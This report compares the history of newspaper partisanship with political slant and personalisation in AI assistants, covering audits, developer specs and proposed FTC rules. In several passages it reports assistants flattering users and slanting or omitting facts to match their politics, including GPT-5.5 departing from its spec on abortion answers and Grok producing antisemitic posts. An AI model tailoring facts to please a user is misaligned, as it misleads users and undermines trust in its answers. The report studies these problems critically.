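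The finding dates from when search engines returned a list of links. A user saw perhaps ten headlines, some from the other political side, before choosing what to read. An assistant reads the sources and writes one answer, so the user doesn't see what it passed over. It may also make the partisan choice for the user, as Hagar's test of memory and sources suggested.

Users can also narrow their results before they choose any links, and this requires no stored profile. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect*, found in 21 studies that people's existing beliefs shaped the words they searched for, on subjects from caffeine to crime rates. The results matched those words, and people changed their minds less than they would have after reading a wider range. The effect appeared with ChatGPT as well as Google. Asking people to allow for it did little good, but broader results from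 a search engine and a chatbot helped.

Studies of personalised feeds have produced less consistent results. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for three months around the 2020 election. This changed what the users saw but had no significant effect on polarisation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) found that switching users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved their opinions on some issues to the right. The algorithm demoted posts by traditional media, and users who left the algorithmic feed kept following the activists they had found through it. The effect of personalisation therefore seems to depend on what the company's algorithm favours.

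### What readers say they want

Demand for neutral news is widespread but not very profitable. The Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?* found that 45 per cent of respondents said they preferred sources without a particular point of view, 22 per cent preferred sources that shared their own and 15 per cent preferred sources that challenged it. Most also thought other people should follow the kind of news they preferred for themselves. But those who preferred sources that shared their point of view were more likely to pay for online news, read it several times a day and share it, so publishers have good reason to cater to them.

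People may want the same from assistants. The blog post *AI's Political Architecture* describes research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer on how Americans judged the leading models of summer 2025. Independents and supporters of both parties did not seem to want an assistant that kept them in an echo chamber.

People may not reward the kind of assistant they say they prefer. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues showed that agreement can feel like neutrality, so someone who sincerely asks for neutral news may be happiest with an assistant slanted towards their own views. A newspaper reader was at least likely to hear neighbours complain that the paper was biased.

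### Who pays for assistants

Makers of assistants earn money in several ways, each of which gives them different reasons to be neutral. Selling to businesses is the closest parallel to the Associated Press, whose reports were bought by editors who wanted text that offended nobody. A bank that puts an assistant on its website will pay for the same thing, because it serves people of every party and one screenshot of a partisan answer could embarrass it. It can also test the assistant with its own questions before signing a contract, which few individuals do. But this pressure applies mainly to the version the bank buys, and the developer can give its consumer app different instructions and a memory.

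Advertising has a more ambiguous effect on slant. In the 1880s, advertisers wanted large audiences, which gave newspaper publishers a reason to stop offending half their city. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and said that they would not influence answers or appear beside conversations about politics. Advertisers who avoid politics will not pay for partisan answers, but they will pay for users' attention and for knowledge about them. This gives a company reasons to keep people talking and to remember more about them. Neither aim requires slant, but a system built for both could easily become slanted.

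A subscriber who pays $20 a month will leave if the answers are bad and may also leave if they are irritating. Most people probably subscribe for help with work, where errors can cause them problems. Dan Williams uses this commercial pressure to argue, in Hvylya's summary, that partisans can post falsehoods on social media and keep their admirers, but a chatbot that supplied falsehoods would lose its users. His reason is that AI companies compete to build the most intelligent system. The argument works best for errors that users can discover. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts that suppliers will be less careful about claims that nobody can check soon.

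A company can also sell reliability. Pew Research Center reports that NewsGuard, which rates news sources, is launching a chatbot that draws only on outlets it considers reliable and shares revenue with them. Its users would all get answers from the same pool of sources, much as readers of rival newspapers shared wire reports. But the people who most need reliable sources may be the least likely to choose such a service.

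### Owners and chatbots with a side

The nearest modern equivalent of party money is an owner who has political aims and can afford to pursue them at a loss.

In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes this episode and a test of seven chatbots in late 2025. The researchers gave each chatbot two political quizzes, asking every question three times in new conversations with memory switched off. Grok had moved to the right on one quiz since earlier testing, but the other still placed it among "establishment liberals". Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, and the other mainstream chatbots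 remained left of centre. The researchers found no sign that the makers of these chatbots had moved them towards the Trump administration, though several technology executives were courting it.

Two chatbots in the test came from conservative social media companies. Gab's Arya scored as far to the right as Pew's quiz allows and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. It changed its answer to 42.5 per cent of the questions when the researchers asked again, and it garbled words. Truth Search, on Donald Trump's Truth Social, runs on Perplexity. It cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets, some of them irrelevant to the question, yet scored on the left in both quizzes. It told users that the 2020 election was not stolen, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Brutally Fact-Checked by His Own Company’s New AI Tool*.

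Truth Search is thus like a party paper that prints the wire agency's copy under its own title. A capable model costs so much to build that most political owners will have to rent one, and its answers will then reflect much of the supplier's outlook. Williams draws a similar lesson from xAI's attempt to make Grok less politically correct, after which Grok produced antisemitic posts that the company had to delete. But Musk does not need to rent a model, and a moderate tilt, like the one Timoneda found in Grok's answers on abortion, need not cause a scandal.

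Governments can also be customers. The Trump administration has sought to limit federal purchases of language models to those that show "ideological neutrality", and its definition of that term is contested. Governments once used printing contracts to win editors' loyalty in much the same way. Federal purchases are probably a small part of the leading companies' sales, but a company that builds one model for everybody may let a large buyer's demands shape that model.

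### One model, many editions

Business customers and, to some extent, advertisers resemble the forces that pushed newspapers towards a mixed readership. Political owners and government buyers resemble the political parties. The comparison fails for the product, because a printed paper had to choose one version for all its readers, while an assistant can give each user a different one.

In a hypothetical city with 50,000 Republican readers and 50,000 Democratic ones, advertisers pay a publisher one cent a day for each reader. A Republican paper would attract 45,000 Republicans and 5,000 Democrats, earning $500 a day. A neutral paper, which would excite neither side, would attract 35,000 from each and earn $700. An assistant that gave each side its own version would attract 45,000 from each and earn $900.

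| Product | Readers | Daily advertising income |
|---|---|---|
| Party paper | 50,000 | $500 |
| Neutral paper | 70,000 | $700 |
| Assistant with a version for each side | 90,000 | $900 |

The neutral paper earns more than the party paper, so a party would have to pay its editor more than $200 a day to stay loyal. This example illustrates the commercial explanation of neutral newspapers. The assistant earns more still, and it gains more from tailoring as its audience grows. The incentive that made newspapers more alike would now reward a company for varying its answers between users, even if no party paid for this and the owner had no political views.

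The example assumes that readers prefer their own side's version. If the 45 per cent who say they want news without a point of view really do want it and can recognise it, a neutral assistant would keep more of them and tailoring would have less of an advantage. Nobody has published figures on whether political accommodation keeps subscribers or raises advertising income, so the size of the reward is unknown.

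The risk of exposure could also deter a company, but only if users think to compare their answers. Timoneda points out that a developer can change an assistant's political behaviour without notice, and that no outside body checks it.

Grok's replies on X are public, so they are easier to check than private ones, and its owner faces complaints from both parties about the same wording.

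## Current rules for assistants, compared with the rules of the press

When a newspaper changed its politics, its rivals could tell from the next edition, but a developer can change how an assistant treats different users without anyone outside the company seeing it. Developers' published promises matter because they give outsiders something to test.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

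OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave and gives each rule a level of authority. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), nobody outside the company can override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm. The other rules are defaults. An assistant may adapt its tone and style to hints in a conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only if someone explicitly tells it to. OpenAI's reason is that these qualities should not "quietly drift based on vibes".

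Under this rule, months of drafting leaflets might lead the assistant to answer the union organiser in campaign language, but they should not change its job-loss forecast. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since replaced, was more direct. It said that the factual parts of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that personalisation in ChatGPT should never override any principle above the guideline level, which covers tone and style.

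Two users could still get different facts without anyone breaking these rules. A custom instruction presumably counts as an explicit instruction. If the organiser writes "argue the union's side" in January, the software adds it to every question until the organiser deletes it. OpenAI argues that requiring an instruction keeps the change visible to the user, but by November it is less visible to the organiser than it was in January.

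The rules are also easier to apply to false statements than to omissions, yet audits suggest that personalisation has its largest effect on which facts an answer includes. An answer that gives the organiser only the poverty figure contains no false sentence. A default of objectivity ought to rule it out, but a tester would notice the breach only if they knew what was missing.

OpenAI also promises never to use ChatGPT's system messages, the instructions a company places ahead of a conversation, to compromise objectivity on purpose. The promise covers only OpenAI's own products. Other organisations that build on its models are allowed to steer the models' point of view within safety limits, so a campaign group could offer its members a slanted assistant that runs on the same model as ChatGPT.

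On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. A new subsection covers how memories and past conversations should inform a model's view of what a user wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

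The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts "philosophically and practically similar", so the rule about facts probably survives in substance. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. Personalisation produces many hard cases, such as the restaurant owner asking what the wage bill would do. A model has a good reason to concentrate on restaurants if it tries to serve the owner's intentions, but also to mention poverty if it tries to be objective.

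OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, and says that training can accidentally teach a model to do something else. Timoneda's audit may have found an example of a model departing from the Spec. GPT-5.5 adjusted its answers on abortion to suit users who had pressed for a direct answer but had never asked for one that agreed with them. The audit took place about four months after OpenAI explained that objectivity should change only on explicit instruction. OpenAI has since retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT.

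In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic asks them to give balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer opinions. This fits Timoneda's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 declined to take a position on abortion in 92 per cent of its replies. xAI publishes the system prompts, or standing instructions, that it gives Grok. In July 2025, these included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them. xAI removed it after Grok's antisemitic posts. Outsiders could see the instruction being added and removed, but published prompts would not reveal a leaning that Grok had acquired in training.

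### Who should judge an assistant's politics

In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published studies of political bias in their own models. OpenAI defined five kinds of bias. Anthropic set a goal of "even-handedness" and released its test for others to use. The test gives a model pairs of requests that approach a topic from opposite sides and compares the replies. Both companies used AI models to score the answers.

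The political economist Andrew Hall calls these studies serious but objects to the scoring. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, he argues that a model may be unable to detect a bias it absorbed in training, much as partisan people rarely feel partisan. He and two colleagues also found that models' ratings of political slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans. He thinks even accurate self-assessment would fail because the public would not trust companies to grade their own products.

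Hall bases his argument on the history of the press. He describes how newspapers moved from party sponsorship to competing over facts, how the fairness doctrine encouraged broadcasters to avoid controversy, and how social media companies later divided, with Bluesky serving the left and Truth Social the right. He thinks AI companies could either offer many models that compete on ideology or a few that try to look neutral. But he thinks assistants differ from earlier media because people treat them as advisers, cannot easily see how they arrive at an answer, and increasingly let them act for them.

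Press history is less reassuring about market competition than Hall's summary suggests. Hirano and Snyder tested commercial explanations for the decline in newspapers' partisanship over a century, and most of the decline remained unexplained. But Hall's practical proposals do not depend on the market. He wants representative samples of Americans to rate answers to contested questions, because no such answer is objectively unbiased. When he and his colleagues did this in 2025, Americans saw a left-wing slant in all the major models except Gemini, and rated Grok the furthest left. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models compared by party.

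Hall does not want assistants to be neutral on every question. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and it declined to choose. Hall argues that an assistant should set out the main perspectives when a question depends on values, and state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. Under his proposal, developers would publish how their systems distinguish the two cases, and outside organisations would check those accounts without ruling on the conclusions. He fears that giving experts the power to decide what counts as true would create a monoculture. Hall is a paid adviser to Meta and the investment firm a16z crypto, on matters he says are unrelated to this research.

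As it stands, his method cannot detect personalisation, which he leaves for later work, because his raters all judged the same default answers. If users instead rated the answers in their own accounts, an assistant that agreed with everyone might get excellent marks, because Rathje and colleagues found that people consider an agreeable chatbot unbiased. The owner and the organiser would each have to rate the answer the other received.

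### One answer for everyone, or a mirror for each user

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a fully neutral assistant. They argue that the centre is itself a political position, and that declining to take sides tends to help whichever side is stronger. Training also depends on people's choices of text and ratings. But they accept the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to get closer to it. The table applies each way to the minimum-wage bill.

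| Approach | What the owner and the organiser would get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Withholds useful information |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as the present minimum wage | Frustrates users and can hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The main arguments on every reasonable side | Long answers, and undeserved credit for weak arguments |
| Output transparency | A slanted answer with a label saying so | A labelled slant can still persuade |
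| Uniform neutrality | The same answer | Ignores each user's circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that leans each user's way | Less contact with opposing views |
| System transparency | A published account of the assistant's leanings | Users who know the leanings can still be swayed |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different leanings | Contradictory answers and more misinformation |

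For a shared factual baseline, the most important choice is between uniform and reflective neutrality. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M is the system, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about users. The formula requires roughly the same answer whatever the system knows about the user. Under reflective neutrality, a user with leaning j gets a version of the system, Mⱼ, with the same leaning. The name comes from a technique in which a therapist repeats a patient's thought without judging it.

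Reflective neutrality is neutral only in that the company treats every user's politics with the same sympathy. In an illustration by Fisher and colleagues, one user reads the arguments for gun control and another reads the arguments against it. Both sets of arguments could be accurate, so the answers would differ only in which arguments they included. Fisher and colleagues judge this approach useful, clear and good for user control, but weak on safety and fairness. They rate uniform neutrality well on everything except user control, since a generic answer is little help to someone who wants to know which candidate matches their priorities.

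Uniform neutrality is not enough either, because an assistant could achieve it by giving everyone the same slanted answer. Fisher and colleagues therefore extend the idea to topics, so a system should express similar sentiment when asked for its feelings about Donald Trump and about Barack Obama. This symmetry works poorly for facts, because two politicians' records may differ.

A narrower rule could avoid much of the conflict with personalisation. If F stands for the factual claims in an answer, the rule would be

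F(M(x | K)) ≈ F(M(x | L))

The assistant could then explain the forecast in terms of payroll to the owner and members' wages to the organiser, as long as it told both about the jobs and the poverty. Fisher and colleagues do not propose this version, which is closer to OpenAI's rule and to the "factual floor" that Yousefi and colleagues tested on medical advice. Somebody would still have to decide which facts are important enough to include.

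They do propose a "political nutrition label", which would describe an assistant's leanings on economic, social and other questions, the sources of those leanings, and the make-up of the teams that developed and tested the system. Newspaper directories once did something similar, but the papers described themselves, and "independent" became unreliable. An assistant's label would therefore be much more useful if outsiders filled it in.

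It would also have to show a range, because in Timoneda's audit GPT-5.5's answers on abortion varied so much with the user that a single number would describe the assistant correctly only for people it had no information about.

Fisher and colleagues also tested models current in early 2025. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99.3 per cent of its answers to questions of political opinion, whereas R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side in about a fifth of its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often gave several viewpoints on universal human rights, where the researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and agreed with human checkers on 75 per cent of a small sample, so only the large differences are reliable.

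### What governments ask for

The American government has so far influenced AI assistants mostly as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order lets a model express a partisan judgement if the user has asked for it or can readily see it. It does not tell companies what to offer the public. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04 on how agencies should put the principles into their contracts.

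The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, has proposed to go further. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in draft in July. The blog Inside Privacy (2026), from the law firm Covington, explains the reasoning:

1. AI companies have led consumers to expect accurate, objective and useful answers.
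2. Consumers rely on that expectation. The draft estimates that they accept AI output without checking it more than 90 per cent of the time, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026).
3. A company that deliberately steers its system towards some other aim, and does not disclose it, may therefore be deceiving them.

Errors caused by the limits of the technology, such as hallucinations, would generally not count. A company could also protect itself with a disclosure prominent enough to change what users expect, but not with a line in its terms of service.

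The draft mainly concerns companies that steer everyone in one direction. Its main example is a Colorado law that makes AI companies potentially liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said the law appeared to push companies to alter their models' output to serve the state's ideological goals, and argued that federal law overrides it where the two conflict.

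The same reasoning could apply to accommodation. A company that secretly designed its assistant to agree with subscribers, to keep them paying, would be pursuing an aim that users did not expect. The draft treats profit as no better an excuse than ideology. But if an assistant learned to agree during training, without anyone intending it, that might count as a technical failure. A company could also meet the disclosure requirement by clearly stating that its assistant's answers reflect each user's views, and the answers could then continue to diverge. In a passage quoted by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the draft also accepts that users may want things other than accuracy. Someone could ask for intentionally inaccurate output, for example.

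The strongest objections concern free speech. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, written for a technology policy think tank, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that the FTC cannot enforce a promise of objectivity without judging what is objective. They point out that it never enforced such promises against other publishers. *The Encyclopedia Americana* promised "scholarly impartiality" in 1922. In 2004, the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because that would have required evaluating the news itself. The FTC did act in 1967 against a publisher whose advertisements promised that a book would answer any health problem, but anyone could check that claim without judging the book's politics.

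Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. If an agency decided that a paper had put ideology before accuracy, the editor would have to change the paper or print a warning. The groups add that developers have no unaltered model to return to, because every useful assistant reflects choices its developers made after the first stage of training. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government may not "un-bias" private speech on social media, and the groups think the same principle applies here.

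Civil rights and consumer groups object for a different reason. The ACLU (2026) argues that the draft would expose companies to penalties for obeying state anti-discrimination laws. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says the FTC wrongly assumes that any correction for bias makes a system less accurate. The libertarian Cato Institute shares the FTC's concern about state laws but asks the agency to use its own powers sparingly, and prefers public education.

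Much of this criticism would not apply to a simpler test that only compares the answers two users get. An auditor can see whether the facts differ without deciding which answer is right. If a company promises to give every user the same facts, a regulator could in principle check whether it keeps that promise. Courts might still treat such a check as interference with speech, and a company could avoid it by making no promise.

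The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data. Lawmakers wrote this rule for feeds. It would apply to an assistant only if regulators classified the assistant as one of those services and treated selecting material for a written answer as a recommendation. Users could then choose something close to the default answer, but people who enjoy tailored answers would have little reason to switch. In the Facebook and Instagram experiment, users who tried a chronological feed saw different posts, but their polarisation did not measurably change. The EU's AI Act, which Fisher and colleagues cite among policies that could promote transparency, does not require a company to give everyone the same facts.

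### Press devices and their counterparts

Some of these rules serve similar purposes to practices the press had. The two are most alike where they control the same thing, such as where facts come from or what a buyer can demand.

| Press device | Nearest counterpart | Does it exist? | Who enforces it? | What the press record suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wire copy | A common factual layer under every answer | In experiments, and partly in OpenAI's rules | Developers | It can reach people of every party, along with any errors |
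| Separate news and opinion pages | Personalised tone but not facts | In OpenAI's rules, though models do not always follow them | Developers | A calmer tone can hide a slanted selection |
| Published corrections | Public change logs | At some companies | Nobody outside the company | Little evidence of an effect on coverage |
| Broadcasting licences | Conditions on government purchases | Yes, in the United States | Federal agencies, through contracts | Firms may avoid controversy to stay safe |

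Editors printed the same facts from wire agencies without a rule requiring it, because shared reports saved money and neutral ones sold to both sides. Companies have less commercial reason to give their assistants a common factual layer, since varying an answer costs them almost nothing extra. Assistants from different companies could share a layer only if the companies agreed on the facts or the sources. In the experiment by Yousefi and colleagues, some models mentioned fewer facts in total when they had to include certain ones, so the layer would need to be tested as well as written.

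Letting an assistant vary its tone but not its facts is probably the easiest rule for a developer to adopt, but it is hard to check. Newspapers had dropped invective by the time of the Teapot Dome scandal, yet some Republican papers still left out the story. Testers should therefore count the facts each user receives, because an even tone is poor evidence that users got the same facts. Developers may also be able to separate tone from facts inside the model, as Sun and colleagues tried to do with their repair.

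OpenAI's change logs disclose changes to its models but don't identify which past answers were affected. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August the company clarified how its models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises, a common way for a user's beliefs to distort an answer. In October, the company made GPT-6 less flattering on its free and cheaper plans but left the main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects such notices. Without the log, few people would have known that the amount of flattery differed between plans. But a newspaper correction identifies a particular mistake, so readers can work out whether they believed it. Users can't do this with a change log, and because their answers are private, nobody else can do it for them.

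The comparison between licences and purchasing is looser. A licence covered everything a station broadcast to the public, whereas a purchasing condition covers only what a company sells to the government. The company could sell agencies a neutral model and offer the public a different one. If it trained a single model for everyone, however, the government's conditions could affect what the public reads. The closest precedent is the government printing contract. These contracts supported many individual editors but had no detectable effect on the balance between Democratic and Republican newspapers, except in the South after the Civil War.

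That precedent is only partly reassuring, because a party that paid a few editors could not change what the other party's papers printed. Today a handful of companies supply most assistants. An official who persuaded them to adopt one definition of "neutral" could affect the answers that people in both parties receive, and those people might not notice.

The definition is already political. The president's order on "woke AI" lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as objectionable. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think the government is allowed to apply such a list to models it buys, but not to the wider market. They note that the FTC's draft likewise gives "so-called 'equity'" as an example of an aim that suppresses accuracy. They warn that a later administration could use the same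 power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines.

When officials define the term vaguely, companies also have a reason to say less. Under the fairness doctrine, a station could reduce the risk of complaints by avoiding disputed subjects. An AI company that wanted to keep its federal contracts could train its assistant to do the same. The owner and the organiser would then get identical answers about the wage bill, but learn very little from them.
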